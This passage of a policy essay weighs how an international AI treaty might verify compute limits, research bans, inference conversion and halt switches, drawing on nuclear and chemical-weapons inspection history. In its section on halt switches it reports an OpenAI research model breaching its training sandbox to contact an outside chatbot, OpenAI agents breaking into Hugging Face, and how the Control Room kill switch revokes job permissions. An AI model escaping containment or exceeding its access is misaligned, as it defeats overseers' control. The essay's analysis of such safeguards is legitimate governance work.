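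The limit of 16 H100s comes from the same arithmetic. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, but two years to reach 10²⁴, which is forbidden. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small. A cheating state could link many such clusters, so the limit does more to stop amateurs and small companies than governments.

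Gathering the chips makes them easier to watch, and easier for rivals to disable if the state breaks the treaty. It also leaves the state with everything it needs to do so in a few places. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy the chips and close the factories, after which a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can watch the chips well enough. The table above suggests that relying on inspectors is the weakest part of the plan, since even perfect monitoring gives only a few days' warning at a very large site.

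The draft would also give China something it wants, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another and China would escape many of the current American controls. The coalition would track each sale. But any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, because a country that built up a chip industry and then left the treaty could go on producing chips for years.

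### Why a ceiling needs limits on research

Finke expects AI models to keep improving under a ceiling on compute as developers find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a single H100 chip could do what 16 do now, and the coalition would have to start monitoring ordinary computers.

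Progress may be much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold each year. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes the fall as fast, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Such wide ranges are a problem for a treaty, because governments would be setting a number without knowing whether it would still mean much a year later.

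A ceiling might slow this progress too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that some inventions help mainly in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook the next invention of this kind. But many useful improvements don't depend on scale, and researchers could keep finding those.

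Scher and colleagues would ban or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for training across scattered sites. The same rules would cover work on better AI chips and ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. They estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential, so inspectors could interview many of the essential staff and track where they work. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

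The drafters call these restrictions regrettable. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would raise a free speech question that the Supreme Court has never settled, even for nuclear secrets. China would object to a rule against making better chips because its chip industry is behind and the rule would keep it there. Chinese commentators already suspect that this is the aim of American proposals. Negotiators could let China catch up to an agreed level first, but this would give it more of the hardware that the treaty is meant to control.

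Limits on algorithm research are the hardest to enforce against a government that wants to cheat. A secret training run needs a building full of chips, but a small team can develop a better algorithm with far less, and inspectors can't take away what the team has learned.

### From training models to running them

A state could also keep its large sites but use them only to run models it already has (inference). Companies could keep serving their customers, and the state would lose much less than if it shut the sites. Iran made a similar bargain in 2015, when it agreed to redesign a reactor instead of scrapping it.

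Scher and colleagues describe one way to change an AI programme without stopping it. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Connecting the chips with slower cables would therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference, and inspectors could check the cables. The state could reinstall the fast cables, but it would have to expel the inspectors first or do it in front of them.

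However, the difference between training and inference is getting less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model according to the results. A converted site could produce these attempts in bulk and send the best ones to a smaller, hidden site that adjusts the model, although nobody has shown how far a state could get this way.

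A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each question, which means using more computing power for inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could undermine rules based on training compute, and *The Inference Gap* argues that developers could combine a permitted training run with a lot of inference to match frontier models. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) tested the idea on published benchmark scores. On one set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments that a model produces as it works) to match the results of models that had ten times the training and used about 111,000 tokens. Extra inference can therefore replace some training, but here it took about 14 times as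 many tokens, and the gains eventually levelled off in every period the paper examined.

That evidence favours keeping a ceiling on training, but it is less reassuring about using models to produce training data for their successors. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running one set of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes such data very cheap, but could not tell from public figures whether laboratories are already improving models this way.

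Conversion also depends on the existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by itself, but that if developers built models that could automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would require far more intrusive inspections. A year later, OpenAI expected its models to do most of its security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Security work is not AI research, but a state that accepted conversion in 2027 would keep much more capable models than the drafters had in mind.

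### Removing one ability

If the rivals mainly fear one kind of attack, they could ask the state to remove its AI's ability to carry it out. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

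A likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, plus the patience to try many approaches. Removing the rest of the ability would probably make the model worse at writing software, which few governments would accept. The same skill also helps defenders find and repair their own security holes. Filtering may work better for subjects such as handling dangerous viruses, where a model needs specific facts that it cannot easily infer from its other knowledge.

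Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone with the right data and some chips can try to train the missing skill back in. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ operations on further training would hardly prevent this. Sixteen H100s, which need no monitoring, could reach that limit in about ten weeks, and restoring a single skill should take much less. Publication does help a settlement by letting rivals test the model themselves, but they could not test an unfiltered version that the state kept for its intelligence services.

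### A switch that stops a run

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can halt its own work, but also that stopping is harder than it sounds. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the company's first in development over safety.

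OpenAI's pause was costly. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimated that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Its rivals did not pause with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. A state that halts alone faces the same problem, with more at stake.

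In September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the barriers around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1.

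The company then built a central halt system called Control Room, which it announced in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, a monitor cancels the number, and the software refuses all further requests. The job cannot ignore the order, because the check happens outside the job's own code. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room fails.

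The important question for a settlement is who controls the switch. OpenAI decides when to use Control Room, so a rival government would have no reason to rely on it. The host could easily promise to stop a run whenever the institution asked, but it could later refuse. Some proposals go further and give states keys to one another's AI systems, so that any state could halt the others' work by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume that states will have one. Giving a rival this power would be frightening, because hospitals, banks and armed forces increasingly depend on the same chips.

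Scher and colleagues try to find a middle way by letting the coalition's technical body order a pause if a permitted run shows worrying abilities. But their draft also gives the United States and China each a veto over the body's decisions, and the article on pauses makes no exception. Read literally, this would let either country cancel a pause of its own run. Each could also prevent the other's run from starting, since its inspectors must approve the run in writing. It would make more sense if the host could not veto a pause, but the pause expired after a few days unless the others agreed to extend it.

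A halt is the easiest change to reverse, because the chips, the data and the partly trained model remain. It is therefore easy to offer early in a negotiation, and of little use to rivals once it ends.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

No state has yet modified its AI programme under an agreement with a rival. The closest precedent is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva in October 1994.

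North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium suitable for bombs, and was building two much larger ones. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor, containing enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered an air strike. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze all three reactors and the plant where it extracted plutonium. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze and put the fuel rods under seal. In return, a consortium led by the United States, with South Korea and Japan, would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished.

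Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but it is harder to divert. Operators have to shut the reactors down to remove fuel, which inspectors would notice. North Korea would have kept a nuclear programme, but one that depended on foreign suppliers for its enriched uranium.

The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, but replacing the reactors went badly. Congress disliked paying for the oil, which often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium suspended the oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and by the end of February 2003 it had restarted the small reactor. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

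Critics say that North Korea took the oil and cheated, while defenders say that without the deal it would have had far more plutonium by 2002. The defenders have the stronger case on plutonium. By American estimates, the two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but North Korea never finished them, and after eight years of neglect they were beyond repair. But the small reactor and the fuel rods had stayed in the country in usable condition, so North Korea could return to them within months.

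A frozen AI programme would probably divide in the same way. Idle chips at a declared site are like the sealed fuel rods, because the state can use them the day it expels the inspectors. A site that the state never finishes is more like the large reactors. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a long freeze would reduce the state's capacity if it could not replace them. The draft treaty would not use this effect, because it would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling but leave enough room to replace ageing chips.

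A country could get around a limit on large, visible AI sites by secretly developing better algorithms in a small project, much as North Korea got around the freeze on its plutonium sites by secretly working on uranium enrichment. If inspectors found such a project, both governments would have to decide whether to abandon the rest of the deal over it. In 2002 the United States and its partners responded to the enrichment work by stopping oil shipments to North Korea, which then ended the plutonium freeze.

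The light-water reactors suggest that a modified programme can be made to last by having it depend on supplies that would stop after a breach. Imported chips could serve this purpose for many countries, though less and less for China as its own chip industry grows. Suppliers can also deliver chips in months, whereas North Korea had only a foundation for its replacement reactors after eight years.

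## How to keep the institution from being used by a rival

A state that accepts inspections or limits on its AI programme gives an international body some power over it, and a rival may try to use that power to its own advantage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks between Washington and Beijing as vulnerable to similar concerns about access, verification and relative advantage.

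A state may fear that inspectors will pass its secrets to a rival, that a rival will control the institution's decisions, or that the institution will come to hold powerful AI that a rival could direct. A guarantee against one of these does little about the others. For example, strict secrecy rules won't reassure a government that expects to lose every vote.

### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq had good reason to suspect its inspectors. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of banned weapons. UNSCOM had few technical resources of its own, so it borrowed people and equipment from governments.

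From 1993 UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi sites, eventually more than 300 of them, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained these stations were intelligence operatives. The operatives had hidden antennas in the stations that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites had trouble intercepting these messages.

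The messages were valuable to American military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM neither approved the operation nor benefited from it. Its leaders did know about a different operation, which listened to the radios of Iraqi units that were hiding weapons. Time reported that Israeli intelligence supplied scanners for it. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to its work and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime. CBS News quoted one official denying that any intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used to try to change the regime.

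One official told Gellman that Washington had added the hidden antennas to keep its own access to Iraqi military communications in case UNSCOM stopped working as it had. Officials had weighed the risk of discrediting international inspections but judged discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous sources. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But a week after a State Department spokesman called charges of spying "unfathomable", American spokesmen would no longer flatly deny them.

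Neither Ekeus nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, appears to have known that the United States was using the inspections to spy. The CIA told only their American deputy. A host country therefore can't assume that an institution's equipment is trustworthy just because its leaders are. The spying also made Iraq's refusals harder to judge, because Iraq had in fact concealed weapons.

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The commission that replaced UNSCOM in December put its inspectors on the UN payroll and took its budget from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should get none back.

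### Outvoted on the atomic bomb

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working.

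The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their arsenal. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bomb first and destroying all existing bombs within three months. But under that plan the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret.

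The veto was just as divisive. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, Baruch built on an earlier American plan that deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment that no great power could veto. Gromyko answered that the veto should stay "in any circumstances", as quoted in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

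In December 1946, the 12-member commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a control body with similar members, the Soviet Union would have lost every contested vote. Gromyko made this argument to the Security Council on March 5, 1947 (United Nations, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). He said the Soviet people could not put their economy in the hands of a majority whose goodwill they had no reason to expect.

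The Soviet position on inspection shifted. In July 1946 Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith, had already cabled home that the Soviet proposal was disingenuous and obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection". A Soviet scientific adviser also warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspections of declared plants, with special investigations in suspicious cases. Countries would have kept control of their plants, much as they do under today's IAEA.

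The Soviet Union made concessions on inspection but not on who would make the decisions. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, gives reasons to doubt that a better voting rule would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. A government that wants no deal can still raise reasonable objections, and the other side may only learn whether it wants a deal by meeting those objections.

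*International Control of Powerful Technology*, which draws lessons from the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The Baruch Plan, for example, won ten of twelve votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, although most of those ten governments had no bomb programme to give up.

### An institution that builds AI itself

Besides inspecting, the authority Baruch proposed would have had the sole right to research atomic explosives and would have been "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, because he thought only the best-informed body could recognise misuse.

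Some proposals for AI revive this idea. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI and whose members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a laboratory run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford. A joint project could also be more secure and more legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single state.

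In Belfield's sequence, the allied project absorbs the remaining projects before it makes agreements with adversaries. Belfield also describes an international agency that could grow out of cooperation among allied testing institutes, and a chip agreement under which only countries certified by that agency could import advanced chips. From Beijing's perspective, China would then need a certificate from a body founded by its rivals to import those chips, while those rivals trained the strongest models in the world.

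Full membership for China would help, but someone would still have physical control of the machines. Baruch had the same worry about the authority's plants and stockpiles, and wanted them spread around the world. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might need 12 months to make a bomb. A country that seized a joint AI laboratory could use the finished model the same day. The members could divide the model's weights among several countries so that none could run it alone, but they would have to bring the parts together each time they used it.

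Oversight within a single country doesn't solve this problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes giving a US government project a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs. The board might restrain reckless managers, but it would give a rival little protection because Congress would create it and could abolish it. Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence, which avoids the problem of a shared one, but a rival could still try to gain control of the coalition that enforces the ban.

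### Guarantees about what the institution learns

**Confidentiality rules** forbid an institution's staff to pass on what they see. A 2024 treaty text published by the UK government requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the minimum it needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further. It lets the head of its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. A special commission settles disputes about leaks.

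These rules work against careless or disloyal employees but do little to stop a government from planting its own people, as in Iraq, or stealing the files. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI institution would be an even more attractive target if it kept training records from several countries in one place. It could instead leave the records at the host's site and take away only cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the files.

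**Managed access** limits what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the host cannot simply refuse. But the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical tests to checking for listed substances, and have inspectors choose a random selection of rooms to enter instead of seeing them all. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their suspicions in another way, a duty that helps distinguish managed access from obstruction.

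A cheating state can use the same covers to hide a violation, and inspectors can then report only that they could not resolve the question. Nobody knows how well the system would handle this, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States also weakened the rules at home. A 1998 law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

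Managed access has worked better in routine nuclear inspections. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and the IAEA settled for a view of the surrounding pipes and valves. At a data centre, covers could hide the cooling and wiring while inspectors counted the racks. This approach would not help inspectors check a computation, because they can't see what a chip is computing by looking at it.

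**Limits on what instruments record** can protect secrets at this finer level. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* describes a "go/no-go" measurement for enrichment plants. Inspectors learn whether the uranium in a pipe is enriched beyond the permitted level, but not the exact figure, which might reveal how well the plant works. Pass-or-fail checks on re-run AI computations would protect secrets in the same way.

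An instrument that reports only yes or no gives inspectors little to go on when they suspect an error. The host country also has to trust that the instrument does nothing else. Iraq agreed to relay stations that carried pictures from inspectors' cameras, but US intelligence reportedly also used the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications.

### Guarantees about who the inspectors are

A state can usually reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has 30 days to strike names from the list of proposed inspectors. Once the OPCW announces an inspection, however, the host must accept the team. No citizen of the accused or the accusing state may serve on a challenge inspection.

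Without a time limit on vetoes, a host could delay any visit by rejecting inspectors at the last minute. Even an early veto lets a state remove the inspectors most likely to catch it cheating. Iran has done this with several experienced inspectors, after accusing the IAEA of leaking its secrets. Nationality is also only a rough guide to loyalty, because an intelligence service can recruit agents from neutral countries.

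An AI institution faces the further problem that Americans and Chinese people have much of the world's experience with very large training clusters. If it excluded both, it would struggle to find enough people who would notice something odd in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Since 1991, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil has used inspectors from the two countries rather than neutral ones. It sends Argentine experts to inspect Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian experts to inspect Argentine ones. Each country knows whom it is letting in and can respond in kind if the other abuses its access. The United States and China might trust this arrangement more than inspectors from a neutral country such as Switzerland, but they would first have to overcome their fear of having their models stolen.

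### Votes and vetoes

A calculation for a hypothetical council of 15 states shows what a host gains and loses from different voting rules. Three states always support the host, three always support its rival, and nine judge each case for themselves. Each of the nine votes to act with a probability of 80% if the host has really broken the rules and 30% if the rival has invented the complaint. If p is this probability, the chance that at least k of the nine vote to act is the sum of C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ for j from k to 9, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j states from nine.

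| Rule | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on an invented one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (8 of 15) | 98% | 10% |
| Two-thirds (10 of 15) | 74% | 0.4% |
| Four-fifths (12 of 15) | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| The host has a veto | 0% | 0% |
| Act unless 12 of 15 vote to stop | almost 100% | 96% |

The two-thirds rule looks like a good compromise here only because the nine states judge independently. If six of them buy their chips from the rival and vote as it wishes, a simple-majority rule will pass anything the rival wants. Under the two-thirds rule, an invented complaint has a 66% chance of passing, because the rival needs only one of the three remaining votes. The state facing that complaint would still be in a better position than Gromyko was in 1946.

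The last row resembles the rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop them within 12 hours. This rule makes sense for inspections because managed access limits the harm an unjustified visit can do, but it would be a bad rule for imposing penalties. An AI institution could also make it easy to start an inspection and much harder to punish.

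A rival can control an institution through its leadership and budget, even without winning votes on inspections. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a campaign to remove its director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the job. Fixed terms of office and a budget that no single member can cut off would offer some protection.

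Vetoes are a further problem when rules have to change as fast as AI does, because a state that likes an outdated rule can block its replacement. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules built into AI chips, with updates that need the consent of designated approvers and expire after a limited time. Baseline rules serve as a fallback and as a "bill of rights". If the parties agreed on the baseline beforehand, a deadlock leaves them with rules they all once accepted.

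### A neutral seat, and a ban on building AI

The IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna, the capital of a neutral country. A neutral location stops a rival from using visas, police or phone taps to control the institution. In 1988, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva so that he could speak. China has suggested Shanghai as the headquarters of its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. American officials would presumably object to Shanghai, as Chinese officials would to Washington.

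A well-chosen host city does not protect an institution from hackers, as the OPCW found in The Hague, or its staff from financial pressure. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which is in the same city. For an AI institution, the location of its computers may matter more than the location of its meeting rooms, and the computers will probably need American or Chinese chips wherever they are.

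The simplest way to prevent a rival from taking over the institution's AI is to forbid the institution to develop any. The IAEA analyses nuclear samples in its own laboratory but does not build nuclear weapons, and the OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories in more than one country. An AI institution could similarly test models without training them.

Baruch's argument still counts against such a ban. Inspectors who have never trained a large model may not recognize a disguised training run. They will also need strong AI to search millions of records, and if they rent it from an American or Chinese company, they will depend on a system that a rival might influence. Under a narrower ban, the institution might use models that both sides had examined, but have too few chips to train a powerful one, and delete any model it had tested. Its engineers could gain experience during a few years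 at a national laboratory, though that would bring back some doubts about their loyalty.

### How states settled such disputes over nuclear inspection

In 1967, countries without nuclear weapons complained that the planned Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would expose their nuclear industries to inspectors while sparing those of the nuclear powers. On December 2, President Lyndon Johnson replied that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to open all American nuclear activities to inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. President Carter later explained, in a message published by The American Presidency Project, that the offer was meant to show that safeguards would put no country at a commercial disadvantage.

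The other four nuclear powers recognised by the treaty eventually made offers of their own, but little inspection followed. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) explains that inspections cost money, and that the IAEA learned almost nothing by checking one more civilian plant in a country that was allowed to have bombs. According to a 1996 estimate, covering all nuclear material at about 875 sites in eight nuclear-armed states would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the agency was doing 8,200 in total.

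A similar offer might be worth more in AI, because if a limit on training applied to everyone, an inspection of an American data centre could uncover a real violation. The exception for national security would be the weak point, since the same chips can serve civilian customers and the armed forces on the same day.

The Western European members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) raised a different objection. They already had their own nuclear inspectors and did not want a second set from the IAEA, some of whom might come from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union thought that Euratom inspections amounted to allies checking one another. According to an official history released by the US State Department, the United States maintained in talks with Soviet diplomats in August 1967 that the treaty had to let Euratom's safeguards continue and that a transition period was essential.

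The 1973 agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's non-nuclear members let both sides claim success. Euratom went on inspecting, and the IAEA agreed to make full use of its work. But the IAEA kept the right to verify the results independently by observing Euratom's inspections and taking its own measurements. The two bodies duplicated a lot of work, which they tried to reduce in 1992 by sharing equipment and tasks.

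China might accept an arrangement like Euratom's, with Chinese inspectors doing routine checks and the institution repeating a random sample. The institution would have to choose the sample itself and include surprise visits. Euratom's inspectors came from several countries that kept an eye on one another, an advantage a Chinese inspectorate would lack.

The hardest of these disputes concerned gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power plants but can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors could not rule out bomb-grade production without entering the centrifuge halls, where they might learn how the machines worked. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the halls at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. The IAEA had no experience with enrichment plants at the time.

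Six countries with gas centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that after two and a half years the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could visit the centrifuge halls a few times a year without warning, and the operator had to let them in within about two hours. That gave the operator time to cover a sensitive machine, but not to rebuild the pipework after making bomb-grade uranium. The participants combined these visits with the yes-or-no measurement and ordinary accounting outside the halls.

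The countries involved agreed on what IAEA inspectors would do, which turned out to be enough even though they never agreed on whether the agency should be looking for undeclared material. It also helped that the same rules applied to everyone who had the technology, including two nuclear powers.

The talks were slow and bad-tempered even among friendly countries. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that disagreements over access had already delayed a common approach for more than a decade. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in the Almelo plant, would make a separate deal with the inspectors. The United States and China would start with much less goodwill, and AI might develop too quickly for them to spend ten years negotiating.

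### Devices that both sides can examine

The two-hour rule worked because centrifuge pipes are large and slow to change. A chip can hide a function in an area too small to see, so an AI agreement that relied on devices would need both sides to trust how those devices were made. A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggested how difficult that trust could be to establish.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways to access or control it remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its security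 chief, David Reber, wrote that building in a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the inquiry could help with that. Still, the suspicion was understandable. A bill in the US Congress would have required exported AI chips to verify their location, and that August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

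One verification tool that researchers recommend, a chip that reports its location, is also one of the things that worried the Chinese regulator. To make such a chip acceptable, its designers would have to show exactly what it reports, to whom, and that it can do nothing more, which a denial from the manufacturer can't do, even if true.

Aarne and Petrie compare several ways to build a device that rivals can trust. The rivals could review an existing design, ideally an open one such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose plans anyone can read. A review would be quick but may miss a flaw that an intelligence agency planted. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards in this way. A new design would take longer, but engineers from both sides could make one another justify every choice, so an unexplained feature would stand out.

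If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own security processor for the same device. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest the added cost might rise from perhaps 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. Third countries could trust the device too, as long as they didn't think the two sides were conspiring.

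This design would also let either side disable the chip by having its own processor give a wrong answer, which would be worrying if the chip ran a hospital or a power grid. It might therefore be better for a mismatch between their answers to raise an alarm but leave the chip running until inspectors arrive. The two processors would also have to sit inside a tamper-proof case that both sides trusted, or inside two cases, one from each side.

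Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each bloc there and assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a tampered batch to a particular country. A jointly designed device would be a natural first project for the shared research that Shih and colleagues want, because neither government would have to admit an inspector until the device worked.

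### What the guarantees cost

When states cannot settle their fear of spying, they may leave whatever would need inspection out of the treaty. In the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. War on the Rocks notes that the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which required intrusive verification. Both countries went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. An AI treaty with a similar gap might cover large civilian data centres but not military ones.

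A veto can do the same damage after an agreement is in force. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW found that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, and the team shut down. The next year OPCW members, who have no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Investigations resumed, and Russia complained that a Western majority had captured the institution.

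The same arguments for and against a veto would apply to AI. The United States and China are each powerful enough to stay out of an institution in which they could be outvoted, so they would probably join only if they had some kind of veto. But the largest sites could finish some forbidden training runs in about a day, before a council that requires consensus could reach a decision.

The scope of the veto therefore matters a great deal. A host could be allowed to block penalties, but not inspections that fall within agreed rules or the inspectors' report, which could go to every member simultaneously without a vote. The host would be safe from punishment by a hostile majority, but its rivals would still learn if something was wrong, and they could cut off chips or resume their own training without the institution's permission. The host would have less protection than Gromyko demanded, because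 its rivals could act on a false alarm, and the inspectors' honesty would be even more important. But the institution could still warn its members in time, which a veto over reports would prevent.

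## How the state that is ahead could promise restraint

Honest inspectors and fair voting rules would do little to protect an institution's members from a state that had become far stronger than all of them. If AI might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals will want an assurance, while they can still try to stop it, about what it would do afterwards.

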